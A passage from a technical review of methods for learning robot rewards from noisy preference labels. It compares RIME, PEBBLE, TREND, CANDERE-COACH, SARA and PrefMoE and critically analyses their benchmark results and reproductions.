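In the main comparison, with ten runs at each of five error rates from 10% to 30%, PEBBLE had higher averages than SURF, RUNE and MRN on all six tasks. The table sets RIME's averages beside PEBBLE's, with standard deviations:

| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 692 ± 193 | 838 ± 133 |
| Cheetah-run | 605 ± 127 | 602 ± 96 |
| Quadruped-walk | 209 ± 107 | 416 ± 181 |
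| Button Press | 50.1% ± 29.5 | 85.7% ± 22.9 |
| Sweep Into | 19.1% ± 29.8 | 52.0% ± 42.9 |
| Hammer | 26.2% ± 32.1 | 42.3% ± 42.3 |

RIME roughly doubled PEBBLE's return on Quadruped-walk and nearly tripled its success rate on Sweep Into. It made no difference on Cheetah-run. PEBBLE performs fairly well despite the noise on this task, so a filter may have less performance to recover. RIME also had a shorter warm start there, with 2,000 steps of exploration instead of 9,000.

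The standard deviations are large partly because they combine five error rates, but on Sweep Into and Hammer they also reflect large differences between individual runs. A success rate that averages 42.3% can have a standard deviation of at most 49.4 points, which happens when every run either always succeeds or always fails. RIME's standard deviation on Hammer is 42.3 points, so most runs must have been close to one extreme or the other. A user who trains one robot should expect it either to learn the task well or to fail almost completely, with failure somewhat more likely.

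RIME and PEBBLE received the same number of labels at each error rate, so the comparison between them is fair. But the label budgets grew with the error rate, so the averages understate how sensitive both methods would be to errors with a fixed budget.

### Trading labels against errors

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME on Walker-walk with 500 labels. Its return was 909 at an error rate of 10%, 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. With 1,000 labels, the return at 30% rose to 741.

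Under random flips, averaging arguments imply that n labels with error rate ε are worth about n(1 − 2ε)² correct ones. By this measure, 500 labels are worth 320 correct ones at 10%, 180 at 20% and 80 at 30%. PEBBLE fell well short of this calculation, particularly on Button Press. The table puts RIME's results in order of what the labels should be worth, as a share of the basic budget of 500, 2,000 or 10,000 labels:

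| Error rate and budget | Worth in correct labels | Walker-walk | Quadruped-walk | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, basic | 16% | 493 | 117 | 38.8% |
| 30%, doubled | 32% | 741 | 301 | 80.0% |
| 20%, basic | 36% | 806 | 400 | 92.2% |
| 10%, basic | 64% | 909 | 484 | 99.9% |
| 20%, doubled | 72% | 894 | 477 | 93.4% |

RIME's scores follow this order closely. The last two rows should be about equal, and they nearly are on all three tasks. PEBBLE's success rate on Button Press, by contrast, was 93.1% in the first of these two conditions and 26.2% in the second. On Hammer, 20,000 labels with a 10% error rate and 80,000 with a 30% error rate are both equivalent to 12,800 correct labels. RIME succeeded in 46.5% and 58.5% of attempts respectively, a difference well within the spread between runs. So up to an error rate of 30%, RIME comes much closer than PEBBLE to learning as much from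 noisy labels as averaging should allow.

RIME still needs enough labels. With the basic budget and 30% noise, it lost its advantage on two tasks. Its return on Quadruped-walk was 117, compared with PEBBLE's 125, and its success rate on Hammer was 1.8%, compared with PEBBLE's 15.7%. A filter that discards labels can leave too few to learn from when there were barely enough before filtering. But RIME with the basic budget beat PEBBLE with twice as many labels in five of the six comparisons on Walker-walk, Quadruped-walk and Button Press. The exception was Quadruped-walk at 30% noise.

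The calculation fails at higher error rates. On Walker-walk at 40%, 10,000 labels should be equivalent to 400 correct ones, enough for a return of around 900, but RIME reached only 555. Increasing the number of labels from 1,000 to 5,000 barely changed the return, from 498 to 501. At 45%, RIME scored 164 with 1,000 labels and 313 with 10,000. Extra labels help only if the filter keeps more correct labels than wrong ones, and at these error rates even a small error in the model's predictions can make the filter keep the wrong ones.

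### Oracle, Equal, Skip and Myopic teachers

RIME's design targets the Mistake teacher, but Cheng and colleagues also ran it with four of the other B-Pref teachers. The table shows its average over five runs, with the difference from PEBBLE in brackets:

| Task | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 959 (+81) | 955 (+24) | 951 (+47) | 952 (+190) |
| Quadruped-walk | 678 (+58) | 784 (+41) | 756 (−20) | 688 (+66) |
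| Button Press | 100% (0) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) | 100% (+0.2) |
| Hammer | 56.0% (+18.5) | 53.8% (+0.6) | 54.8% (−0.6) | 70.6% (+22.2) |

The improvements are clear only on Walker-walk. On Quadruped-walk and Hammer, the differences are all small compared with the spread between runs, and on Button Press there is nothing to gain.

The gain of 81 points with the Oracle teacher probably comes from the warm start, because the Oracle gives no wrong labels to filter out. On the same task, RIME leads PEBBLE by 160 points when 10% of labels are flipped, so as much as half of that lead may come from better learning in general.

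With the Myopic teacher, RIME scored almost the same as with the Oracle, while PEBBLE's return fell to 763. The filter may catch some of the Myopic teacher's errors. A reward model that scores single steps cannot fully reproduce a preference for segments that end well, and the labels it cannot fit will have large losses. But the warm start could also explain the result, and Cheng and colleagues ran the ablation only with the Mistake teacher.

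The filter rarely affects the Equal teacher's ties. On Walker-walk with 30% flips, its threshold settled at 0.972, and at that level it drops a tie only if the model gives one of the clips a probability above 96% of being preferred. Reversing a tie's label has no effect, because the label rates both clips equally.

These tests leave out the Stoc teacher, although B-Pref found it to be one of the two most harmful. Its errors fall on close pairs, where a filter based on losses is weakest. Good results with the other five teachers are therefore weak evidence of how well RIME handles such errors.

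### A rerun with lower scores on Walker

Li and colleagues reran RIME in 2026 as a baseline for their study of other kinds of noise. With uniform noise on Walker-walk, they obtained returns of 848 at a 10% error rate, 633 at 20%, 363 at 30% and 120 at 40%. The return at 30% is less than half the 741 that Cheng and colleagues reported.

The two teams list mostly the same settings for this task. At 20% and 30%, both used 1,000 labels in batches of 100, 9,000 steps of exploration and the same learning rate for SAC, and these scores are all averages over five runs. At 10%, Li and colleagues still used 1,000 labels, but Cheng and colleagues used 500. The rules for choosing pairs may also differ. Cheng and colleagues used disagreement sampling, while Li and colleagues list several rules that their software supports without saying which one they used.

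The table compares the two sets of results where the label budgets are the same, which is 1,000 labels on Walker-walk and 4,000 on Quadruped-walk:

| Task and error rate | RIME, Cheng and colleagues | RIME, Li and colleagues | PEBBLE, Cheng and colleagues | PEBBLE, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, 20% | 894 | 633 | 656 | 563 |
| Walker-walk, 30% | 741 | 363 | 431 | 535 |
| Quadruped-walk, 20% | 477 | 328 | 212 | 175 |
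| Quadruped-walk, 30% | 301 | 313 | 165 | 130 |

The results clearly disagree only for RIME on Walker-walk, where both gaps are more than three times their standard error and so are unlikely to be due to chance. The other differences in the table could be due to chance. A smaller label budget can't explain the Walker-walk gaps, since Cheng and colleagues' runs with only 500 labels scored 806 and 493. If the rule for choosing pairs is responsible, it must have hurt RIME much more than PEBBLE, which is possible because RIME's filter depends on how close the chosen pairs are.

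Li and colleagues reproduced other parts of the original results. In their rerun, RIME scored more than twice as much as PEBBLE on Quadruped-walk at error rates of 10% and 30%, and nearly twice as much at 20%. On Cheetah-run, the two methods again scored about the same up to 30%, even though Li and colleagues used half the original learning rate for the policy. On the three Meta-World tasks, they measured return instead of success, so their numbers can't be compared with the original ones, but RIME beat PEBBLE on every task at every error rate. On Button Press at 30%, RIME's return was 2,782 and PEBBLE's was 259.

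On Walker-walk, however, RIME had no consistent advantage over PEBBLE in the rerun. It scored 363 at 30%, which is closer to Cheng and colleagues' results without the warm start (457) or without the rule that drops labels (492) than to their result for the full method. Li and colleagues state that they pre-trained the reward model as in RIME, so a missing warm start is not an obvious explanation. The disagreement matters most for the warm start, because almost all the evidence that it greatly improves the filter comes from Walker-walk.

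## Reward models that select data for each other, with a few demonstrations

RIME filters labels with the same reward model that it trains on them, so the filter's mistakes feed back into the model. RIME's warm start may improve the first predictions, but it doesn't prevent this feedback.

When Han and colleagues proposed co-teaching for image classifiers, they compared it to students checking each other's exam papers, since a classmate finds errors more easily than the student who made them. *TREND*, which Huang, Levy and colleagues presented in 2025, applies this idea to reward models. It also gives the robot one to three recordings of an expert doing the task.

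### How three networks exchange labels

PEBBLE and RIME already use three reward networks, and RIME averages their predictions to decide which labels to trust. In TREND, each network makes its own selection and hands it to another. Huang and colleagues call this tri-teaching. For each batch of labelled pairs:

1. Each network computes the cross-entropy loss of every label.
2. Each network selects the 60% of labels with the smallest loss.
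3. Network 1 passes its selection to network 2, network 2 to network 3, and network 3 to network 1.
4. Each network takes a gradient step on the labels it has received.

The table shows a made-up batch of five pairs, two of them with flipped labels. The numbers are the probabilities that each network assigns to the teacher's label, and each network selects the three pairs with the highest probabilities.

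| Pair | Label | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | Correct | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| C | Correct | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| D | Flipped | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| E | Flipped | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Network 1 selects A, B and D but trains on A, B and C, which network 3 selected. If it trained on its own selection, it would become more confident about D, whose label is wrong, and would never train on C, which could correct the error.

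Of the other two networks, network 2 receives the flipped label D, and network 3, which made no mistakes, receives the flipped label E. The exchange doesn't remove any wrong labels from the batch's selections. It even strengthens their effect on training, because D now reaches a network that assigns it a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.60. However, network 1's mistake no longer feeds straight back into network 1. It can return only if the later selections of networks 2 and 3 repeat it.

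This works only while the networks make different mistakes. Huang and colleagues start them from different random weights and show them the data in different orders, but that may not be enough in a long training run. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, trained pairs of co-teaching networks on handwritten digits and found that their predictions gradually converged. Two networks that agree on everything select the same labels, so exchanging selections has no effect. Yu and colleagues kept the networks different by first discarding every example on which they agreed, then selecting the examples with small losses from the rest.

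TREND has no such step. New labels keep arriving during its training, and disagreement sampling chooses pairs on which the networks differ, so the networks may become alike more slowly than image classifiers that see the same data 200 times. Huang and colleagues don't report how different the networks remain.

### How clean the selected labels are

On Hammer, Huang and colleagues found that when 40% of the teacher's labels were wrong, about 80% of the labels selected to train the reward networks were correct. Out of 100 labels, tri-teaching therefore keeps 60, of which 48 are right and 12 are wrong, and discards 12 right ones and 28 wrong ones. Choosing 60 labels at random would keep 36 right ones and a perfect filter would keep all 60, so tri-teaching falls about halfway between the two.

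Whether discarding labels helps depends on how much information they carried. Under random flips, n labels with error rate ε carry about as much information as n(1 − 2ε)² correct ones. The table shows this estimate for 100 labels before selection and for the 60 that remain, using the gains in label quality from *TREND*.

| Error rate | Correct after selection | Worth before selection | Worth after selection |
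|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.3% | 36 | 45 |
| 25% | 90.9% | 25 | 40 |
| 30% | 87.6% | 16 | 34 |
| 35% | 83.5% | 9 | 27 |
| 40% | 78.8% | 4 | 20 |

Selection multiplies the value of the labels by about five at an error rate of 40%, but by only 1.25 at 20%. These figures are probably too high, because the formula assumes that the remaining errors are random, whereas a wrong label survives selection because it fits a network's predictions. Many of the correct labels that survive also match what the networks already predict, so training on them adds little.

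The best selection rate depends on the error rate. At 40% errors, 60 of every 100 labels are right, so 60% is the largest share that could be free of errors. At 20%, the same rate must throw away at least 20 correct labels. Huang and colleagues tried rates from 50% to 65% on Hammer with 40% of labels flipped. Results were fairly stable but could suffer when the rate was too high or too low, and they suggest matching the rate to the estimated share of correct labels. (One copy of *TREND* prints the rate as 40%, which is presumably the share discarded.)

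Han and colleagues suggest using validation data to estimate the share of wrong labels. Yu and colleagues consider such estimates unreliable and recommend dropping somewhat more labels than the estimate implies, for example keeping 60% when about 30% seem wrong. RIME doesn't need the estimate because it uses a moving threshold.

### What the demonstrations do

TREND replaces PEBBLE's novelty-driven exploration with behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to copy an expert. For each state in the recordings, the loss is the squared distance between the policy's action and the expert's:

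$$L_{\text{BC}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{expert}}\left[\,\lVert \pi(s) - a \rVert^2\,\right]$$

The recordings stay in use after this first phase. Half of each batch for the policy initially comes from the expert data, and this share falls to a quarter over the first 50,000 steps. The policy trains on the rest of the batch with the ordinary SAC loss, and the two losses are added together:

$$L = L_{\text{SAC}} + 4\,L_{\text{BC}}$$

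Training lasts one million steps, or two million on Hammer, so the expert share reaches its final level within the first 5%. After that, a quarter of every batch comes from the same one to three expert demonstrations.

The cloning loss doesn't involve the reward model, so wrong labels cannot affect it. If the learned reward pulls the policy towards useless behaviour, the cloning loss pulls it back towards the expert's. The demonstrations should also make the teacher's labels more useful, because a cloned policy gets near the button from the start and the teacher compares two failures less often.

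Using demonstrations requires somebody who can perform the task, which learning from comparisons alone doesn't. One demonstration of pressing a button is easy to collect, but for a task such as a backflip it may be impossible to get.

### Results with flipped labels

Huang and colleagues tested TREND on three Meta-World tasks with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped, using five runs for each combination. They compared it with PEBBLE and RIME, both as originally designed and with the same demonstrations, and with behaviour cloning alone. TREND did best on every task at every error rate. These are its approximate results at 40%:

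| Task | Demonstrations | TREND's success rate | Lead over baselines with the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 1 | About 90% | Nearly 40 points |
| Drawer Open | 2 | Over 80% | 60 points |
| Hammer | 3 | Over 80% | 70 points |

These results are striking because RIME had failed on Cheetah-run at the same error rate. But Huang and colleagues don't state how many labels each run used, and the success of both PEBBLE and RIME depends heavily on that number. Their results therefore can't be compared with those of Cheng and colleagues, who also stopped at a 30% error rate on manipulation tasks.

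The comparison may also put RIME at a disadvantage. RIME's warm start depends on the exploration phase, which TREND replaces with cloning when it adds demonstrations. If Huang and colleagues made the same change to RIME, it lost its warm start. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on Button Press, removing the warm start lowered performance by about 15 points at most, which could hardly explain a gap of 70 points on Hammer.

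No independent group has yet confirmed TREND's results. Li and colleagues reran RIME and several other methods in 2026 but left out TREND because they could not find open-source code for it.

### Separating selection from clean data

TREND changes how the reward model picks its labels and also gives the policy clean data, so its total score doesn't show which of the two matters. Huang and colleagues separated them on Button Press with 40% of labels flipped:

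| | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| All labels (PEBBLE) | Fails completely | Avoids total failure, but stays weak |
| Tri-teaching | About 40% | About 90% |

Without demonstrations, selection raises success from almost zero to 40%, and one demonstration adds another 50 points. TREND beats the baselines by nearly 40 points when they get the same demonstration. Selection therefore adds at least that much when a demonstration is available, and PEBBLE with a demonstration can't be much above 50%. On this task, each component seems to contribute about the same amount with or without the other.

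On Hammer, by contrast, TREND leads by 70 points, so PEBBLE and RIME had little success with three demonstrations but no tri-teaching. Clean data for the policy apparently can't make up for a bad reward model on a harder task. How well tri-teaching would do on Hammer without demonstrations is unknown, so the main claim of high success at 40% noise holds only for tri-teaching and demonstrations together.

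Another experiment on Hammer, again at 40%, tested whether the networks need to exchange their selections. In the self-teaching version, each network trained on its own small-loss selection. This did better than PEBBLE but worse than tri-teaching, so dropping labels with large losses explains part of the gain and exchanging selections explains the rest. How much the exchange adds is uncertain, because the experiment had five runs on a single task and results on Hammer varied a lot in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

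The measurements of label quality don't show whether tri-teaching selects cleaner labels than self-teaching, because they compare tri-teaching only with no selection. If both select equally clean labels, tri-teaching's advantage must come from having the models select labels for each other. The demonstrations could also have helped make the selected labels clean, since TREND normally uses three on Hammer and a more capable policy produces clips that are easier to rank.

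### Labels from a vision-language model

Huang and colleagues also replaced the simulated teacher with Gemini-1.5-Flash, a 2024 model that takes images and text. They followed RL-VLM-F, an earlier method in which such a model labels pairs of images. Gemini received a description of the task and rendered images of the two segments, and it could decline to choose.

On Drawer Open, it was right on 60.7% of the pairs and wrong on 36.4%. It gave no preference on the remaining 2.9%, which the program skipped. About 37.5% of the labels used for training were therefore wrong, so a selection rate of 60% fits well, being close to the 62.5% that were right.

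With these labels, RL-VLM-F succeeded in about 20% of attempts, or about 40% with a demonstration, while TREND reached about 90%. RL-VLM-F scored higher in its original paper, but its published code always starts the arm and the goal in the same positions, whereas Huang and colleagues randomised both. They mention one demonstration for RL-VLM-F, but TREND usually uses two for Drawer Open, so the extra demonstration might explain part of the gap.

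On Hammer and Button Press, up to 50% of the model's labels were wrong, which leaves a filter almost no useful signal, and both methods struggled. TREND had pressed the button nine times out of ten with one demonstration and 40% wrong labels. If the demonstration had been the main reason for that success, TREND should have kept performing well when the labels became uninformative, so the drop in performance suggests that it also relied on the labels.

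Later measurements suggest that the error rate depends heavily on the model and the task. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) puts it at 20–30%, and in *VLM-AR3L* (2026), the newer Gemini-2.0-Flash labelled more than 70% of image pairs correctly on every task. TREND worked with simulated flips at similar error rates. Small models can still do much worse. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) used an open model with 16 billion parameters, which labelled 59.4% of pairs correctly on Button Press but only 47.7% on Drawer Open, no better than chance. Gemini was more accurate on Drawer Open than on Button Press.

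The small model also chose the second image in at least 80% of its answers, and in 93% on Drawer Open. Müller and Kudenko found this by submitting every pair in both orders. A program could use the same check to discard contradictory answers before training any reward network on them, but this would take twice as many labelling queries.

Müller and Kudenko protect the policy from bad labels with a built-in reward for completing the task, rather than with demonstrations. The labels train a function Φ that scores how promising a state is, and the policy receives a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to s′. A robot that moves to a promising state and back gains nothing overall, so wrong labels can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. On a door-opening task with simulated label flips, the robot learned even when every label was wrong, and learned faster when at least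 60% were right. This protection is stronger than TREND's, but it requires a program that can detect success.

### CANDERE-COACH and its clean examples

A related method, *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024), filters a teacher's good-or-bad ratings of single actions and uses them to train a policy without a reward model. The underlying algorithm, Deep COACH, makes actions rated good more likely and actions rated bad less likely.

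To deal with wrong ratings, the method adds a classifier that predicts the rating from the state and the action. It learns first from a small set of correct examples and then handles each batch as follows:

1. The classifier computes the loss of every rating.
2. It keeps the ratings with the smallest losses. The share it keeps is one minus the error rate, which the method assumes is known.
3. It reverses some of the ratings with the largest losses.
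4. The policy and the classifier both train on the kept and reversed ratings.

Li, Das and Taylor tested this method on balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and fetching a key to open a door, with ten runs each. It beat Deep COACH at error rates of 30% and 40%, even when Deep COACH had the same correct examples. Reversing labels mattered more than in RIME, and the method failed the spacecraft task without it. At a 40% error rate, the full method became unstable on the pole task, and its average score on the spacecraft task was too low to count as success.

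The method needs only 20 to 25 correct examples for the pole, 12 for the door and 150 for the spacecraft, but supplying them is more demanding than these numbers suggest. To create them, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, used it to find the best action in each sampled state, and labelled that action good and every other action bad. Li, Das and Taylor motivate learning from feedback by saying that judging an action is easier than naming the best one, but whoever supplies these examples has to name the best one, so they are closer to demonstrations than to ratings. Labelling every other action bad also works only when the list of possible actions is short, so it wouldn't work for a robot arm with continuous motor commands.

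On the pole task, the method still worked when 10% or 20% of the examples were wrong, but it began to deteriorate at 30%. The examples weren't enough on their own; the classifier also had to keep learning. When it stopped after its first phase, its selections got worse as the policy reached unfamiliar states. When it kept learning, with 25 correct examples and 30% of ratings wrong, about 95% of the ratings it selected were correct. With 40% of ratings wrong, that share fell and fluctuated even though the classifier kept learning.

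## Learning from a fixed set of noisy comparisons

The methods so far collect feedback while the policy trains. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard offline setting, in which all the data are collected before training. The data consist of recorded behaviour without rewards and preference labels on some pairs of segments from it. The robot never acts in its environment during training. Most offline methods fit a reward model to the labels, use it to assign a reward to every recorded step, and train a policy on the result.

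When labels are noisy, a fixed dataset has the advantage that a bad policy can't make later questions to the teacher worse. But the learner gets no new labels to outnumber early errors or correct the reward model.

RIME's filter needs changes to work on a fixed set of comparisons. Its warm start relies on an exploration phase, which offline learning doesn't have, and its threshold includes an uncertainty term to allow for unfamiliar clips that arrive as the policy changes. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an offline version that makes 10,000 passes over one set of 2,000 labelled pairs. The weight of the uncertainty term reaches its minimum after 3,000 passes. When a label is above RIME's upper threshold, the program reverses it for one pass only. *PrefMoE* describes no replacement for the warm start.

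So many passes give the networks time to memorise wrong labels. To limit this, Yuan, Wang and colleagues hold back 10% of the labels and keep the version of the reward model that predicts them best. Their segments are 200 steps long, so an average reward difference of 0.035 per step is enough to reverse a label, a quarter of the difference needed with 50-step segments.

### How SARA replaces pairs with two sets

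Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz considered RIME hard to adapt to fixed labels and took a different approach. Their method SARA, from *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026), learns what the preferred segments have in common and rewards behaviour that resembles them:

1. The program splits every pair, putting the winner in a preferred set and the loser in a non-preferred set. Both segments of a tie go into both sets.
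2. A transformer, a network that can relate any step of a segment to any other, turns each segment into a single vector.
3. The program divides each set at random into two subsets. A second transformer combines the vectors in each subset into one vector, which gives two preferred vectors and two non-preferred ones.
4. Training pulls the two vectors from the same set together and pushes vectors from different sets apart. The program draws new subsets on every pass.
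5. After training, the whole preferred set goes through both transformers and yields one fixed vector, z*.
6. The reward at step t is the cosine similarity between z* and the vector for the recorded behaviour up to that step.

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the first preferred vector p₁, the contrastive loss in step 4 is

$$L(p_1) = -\ln \frac{e^{\cos(p_1,p_2)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(p_1,p_2)/\tau} + e^{\cos(p_1,n_1)/\tau} + e^{\cos(p_1,n_2)/\tau}}$$

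where p₂ is the other preferred vector, n₁ and n₂ are the non-preferred ones, and τ = 0.1. If all three similarities are equal, the loss is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If p₁ has a similarity of 0.9 to p₂ but only 0.5 and 0.6 to the others, the loss is 0.07.

A single wrong label should matter less here than in Bradley–Terry training, where it can outweigh more than a hundred correct ones. In SARA, a flip puts two segments in the wrong sets, where each is one member among hundreds. Suppose, as a simplification, that the second transformer just averaged its inputs. If the winners' average vector is w and the losers' is l, then flipping a fraction ε of the labels changes the difference between the sets to

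$$\left[(1-\varepsilon)w + \varepsilon l\right] - \left[\varepsilon w + (1-\varepsilon) l\right] = (1-2\varepsilon)(w-l)$$

Label noise multiplies the difference by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the error rate, which shrinks it but keeps its direction. The same factor applies to pairwise training, so SARA isn't exempt from the effects of noise. At an error rate of 40%, only a fifth of the difference remains, and with few labels random variation can hide it.

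The real transformer can do better than an average by giving less weight to members that don't fit. On one dataset, Rajaram and colleagues plotted the vectors of all segments and found that segments with a low true reward but a "preferred" label lay far from z*.

Splitting the pairs into preferred and non-preferred sets also loses information. If segment A is preferred to B and B is preferred to C, a pairwise model can place B between the other two, but SARA puts B in both sets, where its two appearances largely cancel out. If one pair compares segments worth 10 and 9 and another compares segments worth 2 and 1, correct labels still put the segment worth 9 in the non-preferred set and the segment worth 2 in the preferred set.

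When pairs are random, better segments win more often, but even if every label is correct, a quarter of the segments end up in a set that doesn't match their half of the ranking. Flipping 20% of the labels raises this share to 35%. Pairs chosen by disagreement sampling would be harder, because a segment that is always compared with others of similar quality wins about half the time, however good it is.

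Yang and colleagues show that a contrastive method can learn from noisy comparisons without discarding any pairs. Their method first learns a compact representation of states from unlabelled behaviour, then searches for a direction in that representation that points towards the behaviour labelled as preferred in each pair and away from the other. On four Quadruped tasks with 2,000 labelled pairs, performance declined only gradually as they flipped up to 20% of the labels, and it stayed above every baseline.

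### SARA's results with added errors

Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on datasets from D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour. The main results cover a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a robot arm in a kitchen, with two datasets each. People familiar with the tasks had already labelled pairs of 100-step segments, 500 pairs for the two "medium-replay" datasets and 100 for each of the others. The medium-replay datasets contain behaviour from many stages of training. Rajaram and colleagues then flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels, leaving out ties. The labellers may also have made mistakes, so the 0% condition isn't necessarily error-free.

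They compared SARA with three baselines. Preference Transformer is a Bradley–Terry reward model that takes the history of a segment into account. A second version adds ADT, which drops the labels with the largest losses. DPPO trains the policy on predicted preferences without a reward model. All the others train the policy with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that learns values only from actions in the data. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. The table averages the published scores over the six datasets, with eight runs for each:

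| Method | 0% added | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | 76.8 | 77.0 | 67.0 | 61.2 |
| Preference Transformer + ADT | 75.4 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 64.4 |
| DPPO | 69.5 | 68.2 | 55.3 | 51.7 |
| SARA | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 70.7 |

SARA's average barely changes with up to 20% label noise, while Preference Transformer's drops by about 10 points. At 40%, every method declines. SARA still has the highest average, but on one of the kitchen datasets it scores 42.7, below all three baselines.

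Individual results are erratic. DPPO's score on one hopper dataset falls from 108 to 29 when 20% of the labels are flipped, then rises to 55 at 40%. To compare methods despite this variation, Rajaram and colleagues applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test across 24 combinations of dataset and error rate. The test ranks the differences between two methods by size and checks whether the larger ones favour one method. SARA scored higher than Preference Transformer in 16 combinations and higher than each of the other methods in 18, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.007.

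These p-values are too low, because the test treats the cells as independent even though four come from each dataset. Averaging over the error rates first leaves six comparisons, one for each dataset. SARA then leads on five, six and five of the datasets, and the p-values rise to 0.06, 0.03 and 0.06. The evidence still favours SARA, but less strongly. The test also leaves out two datasets of a robot hand turning a pen, where most methods scored about the same and results varied widely.

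A bigger problem is that policy scores can be a poor measure of reward quality here. IQL with the true reward averages 76.2 on the same six datasets, slightly less than SARA with 20% of its labels flipped. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 offline agents, many of them with rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the true reward with its sign reversed. Agents with these wrong rewards still did well on a number of datasets. Offline algorithms avoid actions that lead away from the recorded behaviour, and a hopper's recording ends when it falls, so a policy that stays within long recordings keeps the hopper upright whatever the reward.

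The effect was weaker on the medium-replay datasets, whose behaviour is more varied, so they are the better test of SARA. On the hopper version with 20% of the labels flipped, SARA scored 83, against 50 for Preference Transformer and 63 with ADT. On the walker version, the three were within five points of each other. Li, Misra and colleagues recommend training with deliberately wrong rewards as a control, but the evaluations of SARA and PrefMoE don't include this.

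Rajaram and colleagues also measured how well each method's reward correlated with the true reward at each step. On the walker's medium-expert dataset, which mixes moderate and expert behaviour, SARA's correlation was 0.84 with no added label flips and 0.51 with 40% flipped. Preference Transformer's fell from 0.50 to −0.14. These correlations are better evidence of robustness than the policy scores, which can be almost unrelated to the reward's accuracy. On the hopper's medium-expert dataset without added flips, Preference Transformer had a correlation of −0.09 but still scored 90, more than IQL trained on the true reward.

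To check that SARA's advantage comes from using sets, Rajaram and colleagues trained a version that contrasts individual segments and then fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to the original pairs. On the hopper's medium-replay data, this version scored 65 with 10% of the labels flipped and 60 with 40% flipped, compared with 84 and 66 for SARA. It scored lower at both rates, but its score fell less as flips increased. Because it changes both the encoding and the reward formula, the experiment can't separate their effects.

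### PrefMoE and disagreement between labellers

SARA treats an unusual label as a probable mistake. Yuan, Wang and colleagues instead start from the idea that people may apply different criteria, so two sincere and careful labels can contradict each other. A single reward model has to average these criteria. PrefMoE instead trains four "expert" reward models, which are specialised parts of a network with a shared base.

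The base processes the states and the actions of a segment separately. Each expert then relates the two in its own way and outputs a reward for every step. A small network called the router turns a summary of the segment into four weights g₁ to g₄ that sum to 1, and the final reward is the weighted average

$$\hat r_t(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\, \hat r^{\,k}_t(\sigma)$$

Training uses the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus a small penalty when the experts' average weights are unequal. Without the penalty, one expert had most of the weight within 1,000 passes.

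For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected the locomotion and maze labels by paying about 100 people without robotics experience to label 2,000 pairs per dataset. Ten people labelled the Meta-World tasks. PrefMoE's baselines are a step-by-step reward model, the offline version of RIME, and PrefMMT, which is PrefMoE with a single expert. All of them use IQL for the policy, with five runs each. The last row gives Yuan, Hao and colleagues' earlier results from the same crowd labels, using IQL and a simple step-by-step model over three runs.

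| Reward model | Six locomotion datasets | Two mazes | Five Meta-World tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | 60.7 | 25.6 | 62.7% |
| RIME, offline | 67.3 | 30.8 | 62.5% |
| PrefMMT | 77.4 | 48.6 | 73.4% |
| PrefMoE | 83.5 | 55.0 | 74.6% |
| Step-by-step, in *Uni-RLHF* | 81.2 | 61.1 | – |

(*PrefMoE* prints 84.3 as its locomotion average, but its six scores average 83.5.)

PrefMoE has the highest average among the methods that Yuan, Wang and colleagues ran, but its lead on Meta-World is only about one point, and PrefMMT does better on opening a door. The last row also casts doubt on the baselines, because the simple model comes close to PrefMoE on locomotion and beats it on both mazes. Yuan, Wang and colleagues say the step-by-step model scored only 6.4 in the large maze because it cannot take the whole path into account, but a model with the same limitation scored 49.9 there in *Uni-RLHF*.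 The mazes are a doubtful test anyway, because DPPO's developers found a bug in how the software places the goals. Rajaram and colleagues left the mazes out for that reason.

The comparison with RIME doesn't isolate the filter either, because offline RIME scores each step separately while PrefMoE uses the whole sequence. Compared with the step-by-step baseline, which is closer to RIME in design, RIME's filter helped or made no difference on each of the six locomotion datasets but lowered success on three of the five Meta-World tasks. Adding the filter to PrefMMT would show what it contributes to a sequence model.

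When more of the locomotion labels were flipped at random, PrefMMT lost about 6.8 points for each additional 10% flipped, PrefMoE 3.4 and offline RIME 2.5. At 30% extra flips, RIME scored higher than PrefMMT (59.8 to 57.0), but PrefMoE kept 88% of its original score and stayed well ahead of both. Yuan, Wang and colleagues suggest that the router sends corrupted pairs to a general-purpose expert. This is doubtful because the router's only input is the segment, and random flips don't depend on the segment's content. A simpler explanation is that PrefMoE averages several experts, much as PEBBLE averages three networks.

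The router has no information about who gave a label, so PrefMoE also can't represent two people who judge the same clip differently. Suppose 60% of people prefer a fast, unsteady walk to a slow, steady one. PrefMoE gives each clip one score, so the best it can do is predict a 0.6 probability that any given person prefers the fast walk, as an ordinary reward model could. It can still learn that people judge falls by one criterion and smooth runs by another.

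### Data that would separate error from disagreement

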